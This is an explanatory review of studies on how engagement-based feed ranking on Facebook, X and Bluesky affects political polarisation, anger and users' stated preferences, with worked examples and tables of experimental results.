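The Italian data come from 26,558 interviews between June 2017 and June 2018. Some interviewees used the internet to form political opinions. After the change, the share of this group who placed themselves on the left, the right or further out, instead of in the centre, centre-left or centre-right, rose by 4.6 percentage points more than the share among other interviewees. The average share before the change was 36%. The group's *affective polarisation* (warmth towards one's own political side combined with hostility to the other) also rose more. The figures in the results table imply a small difference of about 0.12 standard deviations.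 The figure of 0.9 in the article's text appears to be a mistake.

The survey did not ask who used Facebook, so internet use is only a rough substitute. Italy's general election in March 2018 is a bigger problem. The effect became statistically significant in the third month after Facebook's change, which is consistent with either a slow influence from the feed or an election that affected internet users differently from other people. The researchers found slightly larger effects when they left out January to March, which removes the campaign from the data but not its aftermath.

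The American data identify Facebook users directly and allow a comparison with users of other social networks. They cover 11,234 responses from six surveys between January 2016 and July 2019. The share of Facebook users who called themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by 4 to 7 percentage points more than in the comparison group, against an overall average of 19%. The largest estimate has a margin of error of nearly 7 points either way, and the smallest is not statistically significant. Only three of the surveys came before the change, so it is also hard to check whether the two groups had been moving in parallel.

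There is some evidence that the change made users' politics more extreme, but other events could explain it. Experiments on Facebook users in 2020 found that switching off the ranking or removing reshares had no significant effect on political attitudes. Germano and colleagues suggest that the experiments, which lasted three months, were too short, and that altering a few users' feeds cannot reproduce the effects of changing the whole platform. Both points are reasonable, and the second is stronger if publishers and political parties adapt to the change. They also make the theory harder to test, since only Meta can change the ranking for everyone.

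### How Meta describes its ranking now

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes a system that narrows the available posts to about 500, predicts which ones the user will find most relevant and valuable, and orders them by a "relevance score". Meta also surveys users on whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict what else they will find worthwhile. It reduces the reach of posts it predicts are problematic.

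The surveys add users' stated preferences to the ranking, which could offset the influence of comments and clicks. But for recommended posts, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* still describes selecting content "you're most likely to engage with". The surveys' effect depends on their weight in the ranking. When Merrill and Oremus wrote in 2021, Facebook did not publish its weights, often arguing that doing so would help people with bad intentions.

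## X's "For You" feed compared with what its users say they want

Facebook's own staff measured the side effects of its formula, but researchers who study X, formerly Twitter, have mostly had to work from outside the company. Their work is easier because users can switch between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological one. A researcher can collect both from the same person at the same moment and ask which posts that person wanted to see.

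### Two feeds from the same user

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 American users in February 2023, a few months before Twitter became X. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen and covered the page so the participant couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order. Many took part more than once, which produced 1,730 completed surveys.

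Milli, Carroll and colleagues' preprint of the study (2023) gives the wording of the questions. For every tweet, participants rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad the author seemed, and how much of each emotion they felt themselves. If a tweet was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right. Finally, they answered "yes", "no" or "indifferent" when asked whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

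Someone who follows angry commentators will see anger in both feeds, so the difference between the feeds is better evidence about the algorithm than the amount of anger in either one. That difference includes the effect of any tweets the algorithm added from accounts the participant did not follow.

### More anger, and political tweets that users did not want

The table shows how the algorithm's feed differed from the chronological one, measured in standard deviations among users' chronological feeds. If 100 chronological feeds were ranked from least to most angry, and anger followed a bell curve, a change of +0.47 would move the middle feed to about 68th place.

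| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 | |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 | |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 | |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

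Of the political tweets in the algorithm's feed, 46% attacked the other side, compared with 38% in the chronological feed. This comparison excludes non-political tweets because Milli and colleagues counted them all as having no hostility to opponents, so the algorithm could have raised the overall measure of hostility just by choosing more political tweets.

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The algorithm also kept people on Twitter longer, so their behaviour showed a clearer preference for it than their answers did.

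Companies test their algorithms for whether users come back, so the researchers had predicted that the algorithm would make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and they judged tweets one by one instead of scrolling past most of them. They reported their feelings just after reading each tweet, so their answers can't show whether the feed has a lasting effect. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports an experiment that suggests it can have one.

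Some of the result may be peculiar to Twitter in early 2023. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data for 376 participants, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. Tweets from Elon Musk, who had recently bought the company, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and the algorithmic feeds of 179. The algorithm also made right-leaning accounts in general more visible, even to Democrats. That advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it, and whether it was verified. The algorithm may therefore have promoted accounts more for being provocative and close to Musk than for being conservative, though the adjustment cannot prove the cause.

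### A trial feed built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to build a third feed. For each user, they scored each of the roughly 20 collected tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. If a user wanted seven tweets and was indifferent to six, the feed contained those seven and three of the six, chosen at random.

Tweets in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in the algorithm's feed, and more happiness. The feed was also less partisan and hostile, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side, including those that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Users' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

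About 16% of the political tweets in the engagement-ranked feed came from the reader's political opponents, compared with 11% in the chronological feed. The algorithm showed people more opposing views, although critics often accuse ranking algorithms of hiding them. Users' own choices would have removed many of these tweets.

This drawback might be smaller on a real platform. The trial feed could choose from only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. The researchers also tried breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility, which would get the three remaining places first in the example above. This version greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side, and it never put a tweet the user was indifferent to above one they wanted.

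In another respect, the trial makes ranking tweets by what users say they want look better than it would in practice. It used each person's actual answer about each tweet, but a platform would have to predict most answers from a small number of surveys, and some predictions would be wrong.

### Do promoted posts match users' values?

A user might reject a tweet because it is dull, so answers about single tweets reveal only part of what people care about. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with users' broader values. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The users rated how important each of Schwartz's 19 values was to them, and a language model scored how strongly posts expressed the same values. The researchers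 then estimated which values made a post from an account the user followed more likely to appear in "For You".

They measured agreement with a *rank correlation*, which compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With n items and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's positions in the two orderings. An invented user and feed show how it works with five values.

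| Value | User's order | Order in which the feed promotes it | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Tolerance | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Achievement | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Tradition | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Security | 5 | 2 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 24, so ρ = 1 − 144 ÷ 120 = −0.2, a mild mismatch. The feed neglects the value this user cares about most but gives the biggest boost to the one in second place.

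Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the posts of accounts they followed, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The correlation with what the algorithm promoted was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). The overall mismatch is small, and for Republicans it may not exist.

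The algorithm gave the largest boosts to posts that expressed conformity to rules, societal security and tradition. It demoted posts that expressed caring, dependability and concern for everyone's welfare. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had argued that engagement favours enjoyment and novelty, which only partly fits these results. One possible explanation is that a furious post about crime counts as expressing security, but Epstein and colleagues did not test that.

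The correlations seem to compare each user's values with a single pattern of promotion, estimated from the whole sample. If so, they show that X tends to promote values that many users rank low, but not that it works out what each user values and then supplies the opposite. A single pattern could also produce the difference between the parties, if Republicans care more about tradition and security than Democrats do.

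### Why an angry reply counts as interest

To explain the mismatch, Epstein and colleagues also examined which posts people liked, reposted and replied to in the 24 hours after the researchers collected their feeds. The table gives the correlation between users' own values and the values associated with each action.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
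| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with. Replies did not follow this pattern, presumably because people also reply to argue. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but these figures do not support that for likes or reposts.

Only 6.8% of the actions were replies, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If replies had 27 times the weight of a like and every other action had the same weight as a like, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total.

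This could create a feedback loop. When a user replies to a post that offends her, the system predicts that she will reply to similar posts. Because predicted replies carry so much weight, those posts rise in her feed, and she sees more posts to object to. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats are more exposed to the loop because high-engagement posts on X tend to express values closer to those of Republicans.

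The evidence for the loop is thin. The data on people's own engagement cover 961 actions by 149 people. If the 6.8% refers to those actions, the result for replies depends on about 65 of them, divided between two parties. The study also did not test whether replying changes what a user sees later, and Epstein and colleagues say that a larger, causal test is still needed.

### Scrolling more and valuing it less

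*The challenge of understanding what users want* (2024), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, offers an explanation of why people might keep using a feed they do not much like. It models a user with inconsistent preferences, using the psychological distinction between a fast, impulsive "System 1" and a slow, reflective "System 2". Milli and colleagues cite the paper's suggestions for how a platform could tell whether it is serving System 1 at the expense of System 2.

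A simplified example shows the problem. After each post, there is a probability p that impulse carries a user to the next one. Otherwise she stops to think and closes the app. She reads 1 ÷ (1 − p) posts per visit on average. If each post is worth v to her on reflection, and the same time spent elsewhere would be worth c, the visit leaves her better off by

(v − c) ÷ (1 − p).

| | Feed A | Feed B | Feed C |
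|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that impulse carries her on (p) | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Posts read per visit | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Value of each post (v) | 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Value of the same time elsewhere (c) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Net value of the visit | 10 | 4 | −2 |

If the company replaces feed A with feed B, she reads four times as many posts and gets less than half the benefit. With feed C, she reads as many posts as with feed B but would be better off not opening the app, and a company that counts only posts read cannot tell the two feeds apart.

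Deciding to come back the next day, or to delete the app, probably takes more reflection than continuing to scroll. Users' behaviour over weeks may therefore be better evidence of what they value than their behaviour over seconds. Milli and colleagues cite work on a recommendation system that uses people's returns to a platform as evidence of what they value.

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested a similar idea with news articles. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read various articles, and trained models to predict both answers. They then randomly assigned 6,488 new participants to receive an article chosen by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference, or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models chose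 different articles. Everyone read the recommended article, including those who had not chosen it.

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

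The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. People clicked on articles like the scandal story more and enjoyed them more, but felt these articles did them less good. The theory predicts this pattern, and random assignment provides good evidence that the choice of article caused the difference. But each person read only one article, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of months of scrolling. People may also report that finance tips made them better off because they think they should.

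### How far to trust what people say

That last doubt applies to every study that relies on stated preferences, but the answers in the Twitter study do not look especially high-minded. Users who were trying to appear fair would presumably have rejected abuse of their opponents as readily as abuse of their own side, yet the feed built from their answers kept most of the hostility towards opponents. Milli and colleagues contrast this with research on Facebook in which ranking by stated preferences reduced favouritism towards people's own race or religion. People may be embarrassed by racial or religious bias but willing to defend political bias.

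In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied American social media users aged 19 to 24. The participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard rates as unreliable. To reduce the pressure to look good, the researchers had them design a news feed for an invented person. They found their feeds more satisfying than one that maximised engagement, and the sources were of higher quality. The participants valued trustworthiness and diversity, but also included posts that the person would find entertaining or relevant.

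Designing a feed for somebody else may not reveal what people want for themselves, because they can be stricter about another person's reading than about their own. The final sample was just 20 people, and the researchers had excluded four others because they showed no gap between what they said and what they did. The study is useful for understanding how young people explain the gap, but not for estimating how common it is.

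Another objection is that the language model in Epstein and colleagues' study may have scored some posts wrongly. Random mistakes would probably push the correlations towards zero and hide part of the mismatch. Systematic mistakes would be worse. If the model took sarcastic posts about tradition for sincere ones, for instance, X could seem to promote tradition when it was promoting mockery of it. The Twitter study is less exposed to this problem because it relied mainly on readers' judgements, and the results were similar when the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets.

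Defenders of engagement are also right that clicks carry information. Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, and their likes and reposts matched their values fairly well. In the news article experiment, recommendations based on actual preferences did better than random ones on every measure. Critics generally don't propose ignoring behaviour. Milli and colleagues want platforms to give more weight to what users say, and report that many already use surveys to some extent. At a workshop, 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that surveys can improve the rate at which users return.

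A feed based on an accurate measure of what people want might still not be a good one. Epstein's team has built a browser extension that re-ranks posts by the user's stated values, and Epstein warns that such feeds could merely echo personal tastes.

### What X has published about its ranking

The data in both studies are now at least two years old. In January 2026, Musk promised to publish X's new ranking code within a week and again every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the first release came on 20 January. A major update followed on 15 May.

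The new system is still based on engagement. According to xAI's *x algorithm*, the description that accompanies the code, X gathers posts from followed accounts and from the rest of the platform. A model built on xAI's Grok then predicts how the user will engage with each post. Each post's score is again a weighted combination of these predictions, so whether the system favours arguments depends largely on the weight given to replies.

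In July 2026, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced that X would show people's posts more often to their *mutuals*, meaning accounts that follow each other. He said the algorithm had lacked information about which accounts were mutuals, and that the reply section had come to feel "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize", according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026).

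Bier said more in August, after leaving the job, in response to Epstein and colleagues' paper. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", or posts that provoke anger, in people's feeds. He said X knew that angry replies were causing people to see more of the same, so it had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts. He claimed that this cut ragebait by an "order of magnitude", or roughly 90%.

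His account of the cause is better evidence for the feedback loop than about 65 replies are, because X could see how its system handled millions of replies and the admission was unflattering to the company. His figure for the improvement deserves more caution, because he had an interest in it and did not say how X measured ragebait. One user's count modestly supports the claim that friends' posts became more visible. *Twitter Thoughts For You* reports that accounts the user followed supplied 37% of the first 300 items in the feed around the time of the change, up from 27%.

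In the opening section's example, where a reply had ten times the weight of a like, such a boost multiplies the reply prediction for the friend's photo by 15 and raises the photo's score from 0.20 to 1.60, well above the 0.34 of a stranger's sneering remark. But if the remark also comes from a friend, its score rises to 4.54 and it still ranks first. The boost also doesn't change the order of strangers' posts, where the one most likely to start an argument still has the advantage.

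## Experiments that replaced the ranking on Facebook, X and Bluesky

X can move friends' posts up the feed and soon see whether people reply to them more. Measuring whether a different ranking changes people's opinions, or how they feel about political opponents, is much harder, because someone with a hostile feed may have been hostile already and may have chosen the accounts that fill it. To address this, researchers assign users different rankings at random. If the groups are large and start out alike, a later difference between them probably comes from the ranking.

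Several of these experiments measure affective polarisation with a *feeling thermometer*. People rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own side 75 and the other side 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. Stray, Baker and colleagues note in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) that the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades.

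### The 2020 election study on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics on a series of experiments. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the one on ranking. From 24 September to 23 December, a random group of consenting users got a chronological feed, while a comparison group kept the platforms' own ranking.

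People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. Guess and colleagues report that they also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, while those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. The chronological feed did not detectably change people's political attitudes or polarisation.

A result like this can mean that the ranking has no effect or that several effects cancelled out. Less incivility might have improved people's feelings about the other party while more untrustworthy political content worsened them. Other experiments in the project changed one thing at a time. Attitudes also stayed the same when the researchers removed reshared posts or showed people less from sources that shared their politics, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess.

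Meta and the academics disagreed about how much this proved. After Meta's Nick Clegg commented on the findings, Talia Stroud, who led the academics with Joshua Tucker, said his comment was "not the statement we would make", according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. Stroud and Tucker pointed to the papers' own caveats, including that limited changes in the last months of a campaign might not affect anyone's political views.

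### Facebook's emergency changes during the experiment

The comparison group had Facebook's usual ranking for only part of the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not mentioned these changes.

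The dispute is mainly about misinformation. Guess and colleagues had reported that the fraction of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which suggested that the ranking protected users from misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues used other Facebook data, on views of links to more than a thousand news sources, and found that the untrustworthy fraction fell by about 24% after the election and stayed lower until early March 2021. They argue that the temporary changes may explain much of the 40.9% difference.

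By a rough calculation, nearly half of the ranking's apparent protection against untrustworthy posts was temporary. If such posts made up 10% of the chronological feed, they made up 5.9% of the ranked one. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24%, the usual ranking would have produced 5.9 ÷ 0.76 = 7.8%, still 22% below the chronological feed. The temporary part could be smaller, because only 51 of the experiment's 91 days came after the changes began to show, or larger, because a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of their effect. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently.

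For more than half its length, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranked one, so its null result is weaker evidence about Facebook in normal times. However, Bagchi and colleagues did not show that anyone's attitudes would have changed under the usual ranking.

Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with whatever ranking Facebook was using during the experiment, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They agreed that readers should not apply the findings to other versions of the algorithm, but insisted their overall conclusions stood. They had also warned in their paper that a different ranking might have given different results.

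Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, but had no right to approve the paper before publication. The company said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Readers could not tell from the paper alone that the comparison group's feed had changed halfway through. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later contribution to the dispute, argues that the problem is wider, because academics who depend on a platform's data and its ways of classifying posts cannot fully check either.

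### Switching X's ranking on and off

Guess and colleagues took a ranking away from people who already had it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also gave the ranking to people who had been without it. They didn't need X's help, because users could turn the ranking on or off themselves.

In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

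The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who changed feeds and people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. A dagger marks differences that are not statistically significant.

| | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people compared | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Use X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6† |
| Prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as immigration, inflation and crime | +4.7 | +0.9† |
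| Consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0† |
| Do not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8† |

Switching on the ranking shifted opinions in a conservative direction. The individual estimates are imprecise. For example, the effect on policy priorities could be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points. To reduce the risk of false positives from testing many opinions, Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. It rose by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. A change that large would be unlikely to occur by chance (p = 0.004).

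Switching the ranking off did not move opinions back. The group in this comparison was three times as large, so a small sample does not explain the result. The estimate for policy priorities was 0.9 points, with a margin of error of about two points either way, which makes a reversal of 4.7 points very unlikely.

Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how polarised their feelings about the two parties were. Someone could come to see the investigations into Trump as an attack on democracy without disliking Democrats any more than before.

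The effect also seems to have been limited to Republicans and Independents, though the sample was too small to establish this. If so, the ranking probably strengthened opinions that people already leaned towards and persuaded few people who disagreed.

### The accounts people kept following

To find out why the effect lasted, Gauthier and colleagues compared the first 100 posts that participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33% and 32%. The feeds differed more in who wrote the posts. News organisations supplied 11% of the ranked feed and 27% of the chronological one, while political activists supplied 27% and 22%.

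After the experiment, the researchers also collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched to the ranked feed followed a larger number of conservative activists than those who had stayed on the chronological feed. They did not follow a larger number of liberal accounts or news outlets. People who had switched the ranking off followed much the same accounts as those who had kept it.

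A ranked feed can still affect what a user sees after she switches to a chronological one, because she still follows the accounts she found through the ranking. A chronological feed shows whatever the accounts she follows have posted, so even a few new ones can change it. Suppose she follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, and the ranked feed then leads her to follow two activists who each post 15 times a day. If she switches the ranking off, 30 of the 130 daily posts in her feed, or 23%, will come from those two people.

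This may also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on Facebook and Instagram. Their participants had used ranked feeds before the experiment and could keep the friends and pages they had found there. In experiments where people leave a platform, they stop seeing those accounts too. One such experiment on Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation, Gauthier and colleagues note, and another in 2020 reduced reported support for Trump, though the effect fell short of the threshold set in advance.

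The evidence that people followed different accounts is fairly good, because the researchers assigned the feeds at random. It is less certain that the difference in accounts explains why opinions did not move back. X shows the ranked feed by default, so people who used the chronological feed before the experiment had deliberately chosen it. They were older on average, more likely to have a college education and more interested in news. The results were similar after the researchers reweighted the two groups to resemble each other on such traits, but the researchers had no data on personality traits, such as a desire for control, that might affect both which feed people chose and how they responded to it.

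Many of the chronological users had presumably seen the ranked feed before they turned it off. If exposure has a lasting effect, that earlier exposure should already have affected them, unless the ranking had changed by 2023. It may have, since Elon Musk had bought the company in autumn 2022.

### Three feeds built for Bluesky

An experiment on X's own ranking can't show which part of that ranking matters. William Brady and colleagues avoided this problem by using Bluesky, where outsiders can write their own feeds. *Nature* published their results in 2026. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one limited the influence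 of extreme users.

The engagement-based feed raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed, according to the university. The 80% figure probably applies only to moral outrage, because Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives an increase of 57.3% for political posts after the election. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language. If 24% of the posts in a chronological feed were political, a 57.3% increase would bring the share to about 38%.

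The participants' posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly as a result. Hardly anyone in the study interacted with toxic or morally charged posts. A ranking can still promote such posts because a small, very active group responds to them. Suppose 30 of a network's 1,000 users reply to every furious post about politics, while other posts get ten likes each. If the feed favours posts with the most responses, the furious posts rise to the top for all 1,000 users, including the 970 who ignore them.

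The engagement-based feed did change what people believed about each other. Its users overestimated how hostile members of their network were to the other party, and misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts. The two university accounts differ on the direction of the second error. In Kellogg Insight's version, users thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was. This fits better with the researchers' surprise at the result and with Brady's explanation that toxic posts often attract visible criticism.

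People who overestimate their opponents' hostility might become more hostile themselves, but neither account reports that this happened. Bluesky's users lean left, so the beliefs were mostly those of left-leaning people about a network of like-minded users.

### Limiting the most extreme users

Brady and colleagues call their third feed "diversified extremity". It showed fewer toxic and outraged posts than the engagement-based feed, and its users judged their network's standards more accurately. After the election, they also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did.

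It is not entirely clear how the feed achieved this. Northwestern University says the researchers designed it to demote people who post constantly, and to make toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more likely. Kellogg Insight says it only reduced the influence of overrepresented accounts and did not moderate content. If the feed demoted toxic posts directly, it is unsurprising that people saw fewer of them. The result would be more interesting if Kellogg Insight's description is right, because a platform could then reduce hostility without judging what anyone writes.

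Neither account gives a figure for time spent on Bluesky. Users may enjoy a calmer feed more and still close it sooner, so greater enjoyment doesn't prove that a company would lose nothing by using the feed.

### Moving hostile posts on X

Tucker and Allen (2025) explain in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that researchers generally need a platform's cooperation to test its features in the real world, which platforms rarely give. Researchers have worked around this with browser extensions. When a user opens X, the extension intercepts the ranked posts, sends them to the researchers' server and displays them in a new order.

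*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 campaign. *Science* published it in 2025. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw, on average.

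The experiment had two parts, each with its own comparison group. After three days of normal use, the extension moved hostile posts down some participants' feeds and added such posts to other participants' feeds for a week.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
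| Anger while using X (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using X (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Less hostility in the feed warmed people's feelings and more hostility cooled them, so the two parts of the experiment support each other. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years' growth in American partisan hostility. But both estimates are imprecise, and the improvement could be as small as 0.15 degrees or as large as 4. The changes in anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably short-lived. The researchers did not test how long the warmer feelings lasted.

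Most participants (74%) said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. This makes it less likely that they guessed the study's purpose and gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on the number of visits, the time people spent on X or the rates at which they liked and reposted. They conclude that any loss of engagement is probably small, but this is less certain given their figures. Participants shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the comparison group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These differences may be due to chance, but if they are real, the rate of liking fell by 16% and the rate of reposting by 38%, which a company would certainly notice.

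### Five rankings over six months

Stray and colleagues used the same technique on a larger scale. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension changed the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, X and Reddit. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept the platforms' normal rankings. The researchers divided the rest among five alternatives, three of which they chose through a competition.

| Ranking | What it changed | Effect on polarisation |
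|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Constructive posts, with penalties | Also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Broken stereotypes | Showed political posts that defied expectations, such as liberals taking a conservative view | Not significant |
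| Approval from both sides | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Added news | Inserted stories from 95 credible news sources with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of the group by about one place in 100. On the thermometer, the gap between participants' ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Part of this came from participants rating their own side less warmly, so their feelings about the other side improved by less than the 2.1 degrees Piccardi and colleagues found.

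The result is also close to the threshold for statistical significance. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Polarisation was lower with all five rankings, which is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers compared all five with the same group. If that group happened to be unusually polarised, all five rankings would appear to reduce polarisation. The researchers found no effect on empathy for the other party, support for political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news.

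They measured the effect on use more directly than anyone else. On average, the new rankings reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day (about 22 seconds) and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased time on X by 0.32 minutes. Any change to a feed perfectly tuned to hold attention would reduce the time people spend on it, so the increase suggests that X's feed was not perfectly tuned. It also suggests that X could have made its feed less divisive without reducing time spent, at least on desktop computers.

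Users' experience got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of four questions. Adding news and posts that broke stereotypes accounted for most of the decline, perhaps because bad news is unpleasant or because the new posts replaced ones that people valued. The ranking that combined constructive posts with penalties reduced polarisation without significantly worsening users' experience, which makes it the most promising of the five. However, Stray and colleagues could not statistically distinguish its effect from the effect of moving constructive posts up without penalties.

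### Feeds ranked by the user's own values

Each of these alternatives builds in a judgement that hostility is bad or that news is good. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues instead let users make such judgements. Their system multiplies the language model's rating of a post on each of Schwartz's values by the user's weight for that value, between −1 and 1, and adds the results to get the post's score.

Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1, achievement a weight of −0.5 and everything else zero. A post about helping a neighbour, rated 5 for caring and 0 for achievement, scores 5. A post about a promotion, rated 1 for caring and 6 for achievement, scores 1 − 3 = −2, so it appears lower in the feed.

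The researchers tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by a particular value. In the first study, 141 American X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and chose which contained more of that value. They were right in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 90% for "caring" but 62% for "self-directed actions", perhaps because caring is easier to understand, or because X's own ranking already favoured posts about values such as independence, leaving less difference to notice. Participants recognised preservation of nature every time, but did no better than guessing on avoiding upset to other people.

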